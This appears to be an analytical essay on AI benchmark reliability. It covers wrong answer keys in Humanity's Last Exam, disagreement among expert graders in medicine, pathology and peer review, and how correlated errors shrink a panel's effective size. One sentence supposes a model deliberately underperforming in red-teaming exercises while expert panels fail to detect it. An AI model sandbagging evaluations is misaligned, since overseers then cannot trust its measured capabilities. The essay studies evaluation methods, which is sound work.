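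The largest audit, Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately. Several leading models attempted each question eight times to show where their answers consistently differed from the key. Alibaba's own reviewers then made the final decisions, keeping a question unchanged only if they had positive grounds to believe that both the question and the answer were sound. They kept 668 questions unchanged.

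Two independent teams proposed fixes for the questions that looked fixable. Models generated further fixes, and in-house experts chose the final version of each question, resulting in 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are unresolved, and each is labeled with the kind of specialist who could settle it.

The 73% of the exam that did not pass unchanged includes unresolved questions as well as faulty ones. The repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and the reviewers left questions in fields that are harder to verify unresolved. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, they marked 30% of the physics problem statements as valid and nearly all the rest as "uncertain" rather than faulty. They could usually decide in mathematics and in biology and medicine, where they found 37% and 38% of the answers wrong. These percentages exclude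 the 668 sound questions, so the rates for the whole exam are lower.

Many of the 1,143 revisions have no effect on a score because they changed only the rationale, which is not used in grading. Zhai and colleagues do not say how many revisions changed the question, the answer or only the rationale, but their scores allow an estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer they changed, and 10 points on the whole text-only set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 10/38 of the set, or about 26%, which is about 560 of the 2,158 text-only questions. Most other models' scores give nearly the same share. If such changes were as common among the questions with images, roughly four in ten of all revisions affected only the rationale.

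A few cases show the variety of repairs:

| Subject | Fault in the original | What the auditors changed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The key placed the cause of a complete eye-nerve palsy in the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem | The answer, to the midbrain |
| Physics | Confusion between several energies gave a negative value where only a positive one makes sense | The answer |
| Chemistry | Wrong molecular masses made the problem impossible to solve | The question |
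| Computer science | The key gave an acceptance rate below 1 for two identical models | The answer, to exactly 1 |

The computer science case is debatable. In speculative decoding, a "draft" model proposes words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The acceptance rate for a word is the target's probability for it divided by the draft's, capped at 1. If the two models are the same, the ratio is 1 and every word is accepted. The question's original author reasoned that graphics chips perform the two calculations slightly differently, so the rate falls a little short of 1. Zhai and colleagues argue that this confuses theory with engineering. An engineer who had seen it happen might prefer the original answer, and the question should perhaps have specified which rate it meant.

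The auditors are not obviously better qualified than the people they corrected. Two firms supplied the auditors, most of whom have a master's degree or a doctorate, while some of the question writers were specialists writing about their own research. Alibaba's Qwen models also compete on the exam, and members of the Qwen team are among the authors. The corrections do not seem to have favoured Qwen, whose gain of 8.2 points was among the smaller ones.

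Together, the audits suggest an error rate in the teens or low twenties. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 points on the whole text-only set, so if the repairs are right, at least 11.5% of the questions had a flaw that kept it from getting credit. The 26% with a changed question or answer overstates the share of wrong keys, because it includes formatting errors and loose wording. The organisers' figure of 15.4% is between the two. Nobody knows how many of the 689 unresolved questions still have wrong keys.

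### What wrong keys do to scores

If a fraction w of the keys is wrong, a model's score is

s = a(1 − w) + mw

where a is its accuracy on the sound questions and m is how often it matches a wrong key. Take the 18% from the organisers' biology, chemistry and health subset. A perfect model, with a = 1, that never matches a wrong key scores 82%. A model that can answer 60% of the sound questions scores 49%, and one that can answer 50% scores 41%. Wrong keys therefore lower every score and narrow the gap between models, in this case from ten points to about eight. They do not change the order unless some models match the wrong keys more often than others.

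Results on the corrected exam support this fairly well. Zhai and colleagues ran each model five times on the text-only questions and averaged the results, which are given as percentages.

| Model | Whole set, original | Whole set, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
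| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Correcting the exam broke the tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen but otherwise left the models' ranking unchanged. Some gaps between models did change. GPT-5.2, for example, was 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the original exam and 5 behind on the corrected one. The original exam was good enough for identifying the best model, but anyone using it to measure how far models are from expert knowledge would have underestimated every model by 8 to 12 points.

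The corrected questions also turned out to be easier for models than the unchanged ones. If corrected questions make up 26% of the set, Grok 4.1 Fast must have scored about 24% on the unchanged questions, against 43% on the corrected ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures are about 31% and 47%. Adversarial filtering would produce this pattern. A question with a wrong answer key could get into the exam without being hard, because models would be marked wrong even if they solved it. Correcting the key would leave an ordinary question. But models also suggested corrections, which may have pulled some of the new keys towards the answers models tend to give, even though human experts had the final say. Having experts correct questions without seeing any model's answers would help to separate the two explanations.

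Wrong answer keys also make models look more overconfident than they are. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions and from 45 to 36 on the whole set. Most of the overconfidence that Phan and colleagues reported is therefore probably real, but some of it came from correct, confident answers that the key marked wrong. Confidence may also help auditors decide which questions to check. When Zhai and colleagues repaired a faulty question, models became 2 to 11 points more confident in their answers to it.

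Public rankings still use the original key. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 55.5% on the text-only questions, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. A model grades the replies, but it only compares them with the key, so it doesn't catch wrong keys. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and Claude Fable 5 never matched one of those, it answered about 66% of the sound questions correctly. It leads Claude Opus 5 by about 13 questions, while experts would dispute about 330 of the test's keys. By November, Artificial Analysis had moved to a test named "HLE-Diamond" in its main index, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

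Models that can use tools such as web search score higher. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7% on the full set, and warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, which may inflate the scores of agents that don't filter them out. An agent that finds the answer key will also reproduce its errors. If 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, a score well above 82% would be reason to suspect that the model had seen the key.

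## Do experts agree less when the work is harder to judge?

Experts dispute roughly 15% of the answer key to Humanity's Last Exam, and most of what they grade elsewhere, such as medical advice or financial reports, has no single right answer. Work can be hard to judge for different reasons. Judging it may take more skill, as when only a specialist can follow a proof. Its quality may be borderline, so that a competent grader could reasonably pass or fail it. Or graders may hold different standards and disagree about work that each finds easy to judge. More skilled graders would help only in the first case.

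Comparing agreement rates from different benchmarks does not separate these causes, because the rates depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Three measures give different figures for the same physician verdicts in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Two physicians who judge the same point agree about 78% of the time. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical models, compares each physician with the others using macro F1, which weights passes and failures equally, and gets 0.672. Physicians passed 77% of the cases, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance alone, which puts kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, at a little under 0.4. Comparisons within a single study are safer because the same people use the same scale on easy and hard cases.

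### What physicians disagree about

A case in HealthBench consists of a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, which a physician marks as met or not met. 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the reasons by splitting the variance in the verdicts into parts. In their model, a verdict depends on how lenient the physician is in general, how easy the criterion is to meet, and a residual that covers everything else.

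| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Rubric criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that physicians are about equally strict on average, but they can still disagree about which replies should pass. Two physicians could each pass 77 replies out of 100 and disagree about as many as 46 of them. The 2.4% also rules out removing a few eccentric graders as an easy remedy. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

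They interpret the 81.8% residual as a mix of pattern noise, where a physician reacts in a personal way to a particular case, and occasion noise, where the same physician would have decided differently on another day. This reading goes too far because the model has no term for how good a reply is, so real differences between good and bad replies also end up in the residual.

The published figures allow a rough correction to the 81.8% residual. With yes-or-no verdicts, the variance among graders of the same case is half the rate at which two of them disagree. That rate is about 22%, which gives a variance of 0.11, or 61% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% for general leniency leaves about 59% for disagreement over particular cases. The other 23 points of the residual are differences between replies that physicians agreed on. Disagreement over particular cases is still by far the largest component.

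Very little predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. The criterion accounts for 15.8% of the variation in whether a reply passes but only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree about it. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed on 21% of family medicine cases and 24% of emergency medicine cases. A statistical model that used the length and wording of the reply and the criterion ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An organiser who could afford a third opinion on only some cases would therefore have trouble choosing them in advance.

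### Borderline cases

Borgohain and Mariathas measured the quality of replies by how often physicians passed them, and found that disagreement peaked in the middle of the range. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%, compared with 38.5% where it was below half.

Much of this peak follows from how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. If each physician passes a reply with probability p, two physicians disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9 and about 6% when p is 0.97. In the 94% of cases with just two graders, a pass rate of one half means that the graders disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge the problem. In a leave-one-out version, which excludes each verdict from the quality score used to predict it, quality explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement instead of 8.3%. Some overlap may remain,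 because the score still draws on other cases from the same conversation.

The figures also support the conclusion that physicians agree on clearly good replies, but not that they agree on clearly bad ones. The rate of disagreement is high in the lowest band, which contains every reply with a pass rate below half, from mediocre to terrible.

GDPval tests the same idea on larger pieces of work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals in the relevant occupation to compare a model's work with a human expert's on the 220 public tasks, without being told which was which. Three graders judged each piece of work. (They could sometimes guess its origin, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.)

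A grader's verdict counts as 1 if they prefer the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 if they call a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, so opposite choices score 0 and a tie against a clear preference scores 0.5. Average agreement was 70.8%. Two graders who picked among the three verdicts at random would average 56%.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the less capable models. They attribute this to graders telling weak work from a human's more easily and seldom preferring it. Agreement falls as models approach human quality, at least on this measure, but chance alone would also produce a fall. GPT-4o beat the human expert 12.5% of the time and GPT-5 39%. Ignoring ties, graders who chose at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time about GPT-4o and 52% about GPT-5.

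A correction for chance would help here. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that kappa and similar statistics fit their data less well because the three verdicts are ordered, but Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered data. In a smaller medical test, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked the answers of five models. They agreed on 89% of the answers from the weakest model, which got 14% right, and on 80% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.56 and 0.66 for all five. Correcting for chance might also shrink the fall in agreement in GDPval.

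GDPval has another piece of evidence that does not depend on chance correction. OpenAI had additional experts review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human. In 23% of their ratings, they judged the model's work better. Their most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but not as good as the human's, so many of the losses were evidently narrow.

Breast pathology gives a much clearer comparison, because pathologists assign slides to recognized diagnoses, some of which are known to be borderline. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a test in which 115 pathologists practising in the United States each read 60 biopsies and matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time. A panel of three specialists had settled the reference diagnoses by discussion.

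| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who matched it |
|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% |

Atypia lies between benign tissue and carcinoma in situ on a continuous scale, so pathologists can err in either direction. Participants rated it too low 35% of the time and too high 17% of the time. Its middle position explains only part of this, because carcinoma in situ also has a category on each side, yet pathologists matched the reference diagnosis for it far more often. The overall agreement rate of 75.3% probably understates agreement in daily practice, because atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up only 4 to 10% of real biopsies.

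Pathologists also contradict themselves on these slides. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who read the same biopsy again after six months repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for carcinoma in situ and 53% for atypia. These rates are close to how often pathologists matched the panel. A pathologist's training and principles presumably change little in six months, so most of the disagreement over atypia probably comes from slides being close to the boundary between diagnoses, and little from differing schools of thought.

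Conference reviewing is messier, but closer to the open-ended judgment that AI evaluation needs. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller trial in 2014 gave nearly the same result.

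The senior reviewers who recommended decisions also noted which ones could have gone the other way. If those count as consistent, the rate of opposite decisions drops to 16.0%, so about 30% of the disagreements involved a paper that a senior reviewer had already identified as borderline. On 24 papers, the two committees disagreed even though the reviewers within each committee were unanimous.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One nominated 29 papers for talks and other special attention and the other nominated 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That level of agreement is 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptance. All of these papers were good, and the committees were trying to pick out the outstanding ones. Experts will probably have similar trouble choosing the best of several excellent answers.

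The two NeurIPS trials, in 2014 and 2021, are the only direct measurements of disagreement between committees at a machine-learning conference. For ICLR, another large conference, *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used the public scores of 36,113 papers to simulate a second committee and estimated the disagreement at 20 to 25%. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 trial, it somewhat overstated how consistent committees are. None of these figures shows which committee was right, a caution that *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) repeats from the organisers of the 2014 trial.

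### Missing information

In a separate exercise, physicians sorted some of the HealthBench conversations into three groups based on uncertainty. In the first, nothing important was uncertain. In the second, the medicine itself was unsettled, so more detail from the user would not have helped. In the third, the user had left out relevant facts or phrased the question ambiguously.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
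|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement are the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they agree. These odds are 0.39 (0.28/0.72) when context is missing and 0.15 (0.132/0.868) when there is no uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55. For real medical ambiguity, the ratio is 1.01, which means no effect.

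Physicians grading for HealthBench judge whether a reply meets a criterion, not which treatment is best. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that a reply explained both options, so they may not disagree most where medicine has no settled answer. But they can disagree about a reply when the question leaves out facts. If a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child without mentioning the child's weight, a physician who pictures a toddler may fail a reply that another, picturing a ten-year-old, would pass.

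The effect is large enough to matter in practice, although the three categories together explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians disagreed on about 19% of these 8,526 cases. If they had disagreed no more often on conversations with missing context than on those without any uncertainty, the rate would have been about 13%, nearly a third lower.

That assumes the missing facts were the cause. The groups may have differed in other ways, including the criteria that applied to them, since a good reply to an incomplete question should ask for more information. Still, missing information is one of the few causes of disagreement that benchmark designers can address, by writing fuller questions.

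### Conflicting standards

Psychiatrists who grade AI replies face the same problem. One described having to imagine who would receive the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), who report the remark in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that the main difficulty in mental health evaluation is a conflict of principles.

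Researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering conditions from attention deficit disorder to suicidal thoughts, and collected replies from four models. Three certified psychiatrists discussed the rubric for 90 minutes, practised on examples, and then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written each one.

The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply conveyed an AI's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the correlations, but none exceeded 0.556.

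Disagreement was high on the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the average distance of a reply's three ratings from their mean. Replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations had the highest average, 0.602. Replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were next at 0.598, and self-harm was at 0.566. Attention deficit disorder was lowest at 0.461. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67, and ratings of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44. The gap between suicide and attention deficit disorder is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

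Similar replies also lower the intraclass correlation, even when the raters' scores are close. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' scores differed by only 0.67 points on average, yet the correlation was −0.15. The four capable models may well have given similar replies to the same messages, so the psychiatrists probably disagreed less than their low figures suggest.

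The disagreement about the limits of an AI, however, was real and easy to trace. Rater C scored 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while rater A gave scores from 3 to 5. In interviews afterwards, C said that to score high, a reply had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Both had read the same rubric, but each applied a clear rule of their own.

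Jafari and colleagues describe the outlooks of three experts. Expert A put safety first and asked of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" Expert B cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail by driving someone away. Expert C stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues argue that the average of the three ratings matches no expert's clinical judgment.

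Some of the numbers they cite are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Krippendorff's alpha for the limits factor was −0.203, which they take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But a constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4, another gave every reply a 3, and a third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though they never disagreed about which replies were better.

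C's average ratings for harm were the highest, at 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, but it is unclear what a high rating means. Jafari and colleagues conclude that C saw the most danger, which would fit a strict outlook. Elsewhere they state that 5 is the best score on every factor, which would mean that C saw the least danger.

Each outlook was represented by only one psychiatrist, so we can't tell whether differences in the ratings come from the outlook or the person. C may rate as many culturally minded psychiatrists would, or may just be a strict grader. All three trained in the United States, and they were interviewed after they gave their ratings, so the reasons they gave may be neater than the ones they had at the time. Jafari and colleagues accept most of these limitations and call their result an existence proof, meaning it shows that such conflicts can happen but not how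 common they are.

Discussion can raise agreement among experts, though some doubt that more of it would help, because it might only pressure experts into conforming. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), 13 British and Irish breast specialists judged whether each of ten slides, chosen for their difficulty, showed atypia. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.22. The discussions revealed conflicting standards, since some specialists treated the loss of the cells' normal orientation as a sign of atypia and others as a sign against it. After two meetings, kappa rose to 0.6.

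Discussion can therefore bring experts closer to agreement, though it's hard to know whether it makes them more accurate. On one slide, ten of the 13 specialists saw atypia before the discussion, and six of the nine who still took part saw none afterwards. Follow-up couldn't show which reading was right, because the researchers had included only patients whose later tests were clear.

The psychiatrists' dispute over the limits of an AI seems easier to handle than Jafari and colleagues suggest. The three would almost certainly agree on whether a reply discloses that it comes from an AI, so a rubric could score that. Whether a reply should disclose it is a policy question, which a developer can decide openly instead of leaving it to whichever psychiatrist grades the reply. Rewording the rubric is less likely to resolve disagreement about how direct to be with a suicidal person.

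Conflicting standards seem to matter less in general medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas found slightly more disagreement where a criterion called for a value judgment, but the criterion's wording and length and the reply's length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. However, their physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts on narrow points, which leaves less room for a personal philosophy than rating empathy on a five-point scale does.

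### Does it matter how much skill the work takes?

Skill has the least evidence as an explanation for disagreement, mostly because few studies have tested it. HealthBench physicians agreed no more often on cases in their own specialty than on other cases. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person received, which they concede could hide a real effect.

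Experts may not know which questions are difficult. The physicians in the German study agreed moderately well on whether an answer was correct (average kappa of 0.61), but they agreed little on how difficult the questions were (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21). When a benchmark sorts its questions by expert ratings of difficulty, the result may therefore depend largely on who rated them.

The best data come from pathology. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast biopsies a week matched the reference diagnosis 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read 20 or more. Practice helps, but that 8-point difference is small next to the 48-point gap in agreement between atypia and invasive cancer. Even the three specialists on the panel, when reading alone, matched their own later consensus on only 80% of the atypia slides.

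The data therefore support the view that experts disagree more on some work mainly because its quality is borderline. The evidence is strongest in pathology, where the diagnoses provide a measure of how close each case is to the boundary, independent of the graders being tested. In HealthBench and GDPval, part of the pattern is arithmetic. Conflicting standards can matter as much in fields such as psychiatry, but three raters are too few to show how often. The effect of skill remains largely unknown for the hardest AI evaluations, because none of these studies covers work that only a handful of people can judge.

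If this is right, experts will disagree more as models improve, even on the same tasks with the same graders, because more of the models' work will be about as good as a professional's. A split panel would then often mean that the two pieces of work were close in quality, and hiring more eminent graders would change little. Developers could check this cheaply by having the same experts grade the same replies again some months later, as the pathologists did. Neither the HealthBench physicians nor the three psychiatrists graded any reply a second time.

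## Why can a panel of experts make the same mistake?

Evaluators usually guard against error by asking several experts instead of one, but this works only to the extent that the experts make mistakes on different cases. When graders disagree, as the three psychiatrists did over what an AI must disclose, anyone reading their scores can see the problem. But when every grader makes the same mistake, their scores agree, so a reader can't distinguish the mistake from a correct judgment.

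### The jury theorem

The mathematical argument for panels dates from 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority votes between two options, one of them correct. Suppose every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters are independent, so knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether another is. As the group grows, the majority then becomes more likely to be right (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

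If five graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%, because there are ten ways to choose three of the five. The chance is 41.0% for exactly four and 32.8% for all five. Adding these chances, the majority is right 94% of the time.

If the five graders share one judgment in half of all cases, perhaps because they learned the same rule from the same textbook, the panel is no better than a single grader in those cases. Its overall accuracy then falls to 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 80% = 87%. A thousand graders would raise it only to 90%, because the extra graders help only in the other half.

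Putting the graders in separate rooms does not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even secret votes are correlated when the voters have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked in the same heat and noise.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and hears that ten jurors have voted to acquit. If Condorcet's assumptions held, those votes would not help predict the eleventh. In reality, the observer would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect another vote to acquit. Similarly, if a model performs worse than it could in one red-teaming exercise out of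 ten, the experts' majority verdict will be right at most 90% of the time, however many of them read the transcripts.

A bigger panel is worse on some cases. If a plausible but wrong answer misleads most competent people, so that each expert is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five experts is right 32% of the time and a majority vote of 25 only 15%. The same large panel could be almost always right on ordinary cases. Its average accuracy would look excellent, but its errors would be concentrated in the deceptive cases that evaluators most need to catch.

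### Effective panel size

For numerical ratings, such as the 0-to-4 uplift scores in Anthropic's weapons tests, organisers often average the experts' scores instead of taking a vote. Suppose each of n experts gives a rating equal to the true value plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent experts, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size, the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the actual panel:

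m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number can be much smaller. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent experts. Adding more experts with the same correlation brings that number closer to 1/0.3, or about 3.3, but never above it.

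| Error correlation | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, expanding a panel from three experts to ten more than triples the cost but adds the equivalent of less than one independent opinion. This is a little reassuring in fields with only ten qualified people, because consulting three of them instead of all ten loses less information than it seems to.

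The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated. It also leaves out constant bias. If every expert rates every model half a point too low, the average will also be half a point too low, even if ρ is zero.

### Why agreement can hide shared errors

Organisers often treat close agreement as a sign that a panel is reliable. In the example of the five graders, two independent graders give the same verdict 68% of the time. When the panel shares a judgment in half of the cases, agreement rises to 84%, but the majority is wrong more than twice as often. The error rate increases most for unanimous verdicts, from about 0.1% with independent graders to about 15% with shared judgments.

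The spread of numerical ratings is misleading in the same way. Suppose that ten experts each typically err by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The spread of their scores would suggest that the average is off by about 2.6 points, but the typical error is 6.1. In *Question the Consensus of Experts*, Gaba, who teaches decision science at the business school INSEAD, warns businesses about this problem when they rely on forecasters who use similar tools and move in the same circles. Gaba estimates that ten such people may provide as much information as two or three independent ones, which is about what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.3.

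Experts can agree because they are right, so ρ has to be the correlation between their errors, not between their ratings. Virologists give similar answers because they know the same virology, and a panel whose members never agreed would be useless. Suppose the true quality of a set of answers has a variance of 4 and each expert's error has a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, two experts' ratings correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, and a panel of ten has an effective size of ten. If half of the error variance is shared by all the experts, their ratings correlate at 4.5/5, or 0.9, but their errors correlate at 0.5, and the panel is equivalent to only 1.8 experts with independent errors.

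The panel that agrees more is therefore much less informative. Its intraclass correlation would nevertheless be higher, because the statistic counts a shared error as a real difference between answers. To tell knowledge from shared error, researchers need cases where they know the right answer by some other means, and these are hard to find at the edge of a field.

### Where shared errors come from

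Experts in a field have usually read the same literature and learned the same methods. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model an expert's judgment as a weighted sum of pieces of evidence, plus some noise. If two experts give every piece equal weight, their judgments differ only by noise. If they look at completely different pieces, their judgments are still correlated when the pieces are correlated. For example, one chemist might judge a model's synthesis plan by its reagents and another by its temperatures, but if the model took both from the same faulty paper, both chemists may be misled. In Broomell and Budescu's model, noisier experts are also less correlated, so low correlation isn't a benefit if it comes from carelessness.

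Recruitment can make shared mistakes more likely. An organiser who asks panel members to suggest colleagues will get people from the same departments and conferences. A data-labour firm that puts every applicant through the same automated interview selects them all for the same qualities.

Shared instructions have a similar effect. The psychiatrists disagreed partly because their rubric left room for personal rules. A stricter rubric would have brought their scores closer together, but any mistake its author made would have affected every rating. For example, if a rubric for weapons plans has no criterion for whether the materials can be obtained, ten conscientious graders may all fail to consider it.

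Discussion before rating lets one person's error spread. Gaba cites research in which an articulate, assertive participant could sway colleagues until the group's decision reflected that person's preferences. Discussion also brings out facts that some members missed, so it may make the panel more accurate even though it makes members less independent. If experts record their ratings before they talk, the organiser can at least see how much the discussion changed them.

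AI tools are a newer source of shared error. Some contractors already use chatbots for their evaluation work, against their employers' rules. If five graders ask the same model whether a proof is sound, all five can repeat its mistake. Using different chatbots may help less than expected. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that the two models with the most similar errors came from different companies, Anthropic and Google.

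### Measured correlations

Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell in a year. They all used the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If 0.60 were the correlation between errors, the 13 staff would have been equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. But 0.60 is the correlation between their forecasts, so part of it reflects what they all correctly knew about the business.

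Kohli gives an estimate based on errors, though for crowd workers rather than experts. The workers did short language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Ten of them were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent workers, depending on the set of questions, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. The true correlation is probably higher, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 workers as correct, so a mistake that most of them made counted as the right answer. Errors could well be more correlated among experts who trained together.

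### What experts predicted about AI

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people predicted, among other things, how AI would progress. Some were specialists in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

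| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Specialist knowledge helped, since the specialists gave every result a higher probability than the superforecasters did. But both groups underestimated progress on all four questions.

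A forecaster who gives an event an 8.6% chance isn't proved wrong when it happens. The table shows four unlikely results, but together they are closer to one surprise than to four, because faster progress in AI raises every score at once. If the results had been independent, the specialists' figures would have implied a 0.2% chance of all four happening. Without assuming independence, the figures are compatible with a joint probability as high as 8.6%.

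The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, as expected when pooling reduces errors that differ from person to person. But pooling could not remove the error that most forecasters shared, and the pooled forecasts did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

Later forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several sets of predictions with what happened. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important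 open problems. With that many respondents, chance differences between individuals can hardly explain the miss, and doubling the sample would barely have changed the median.

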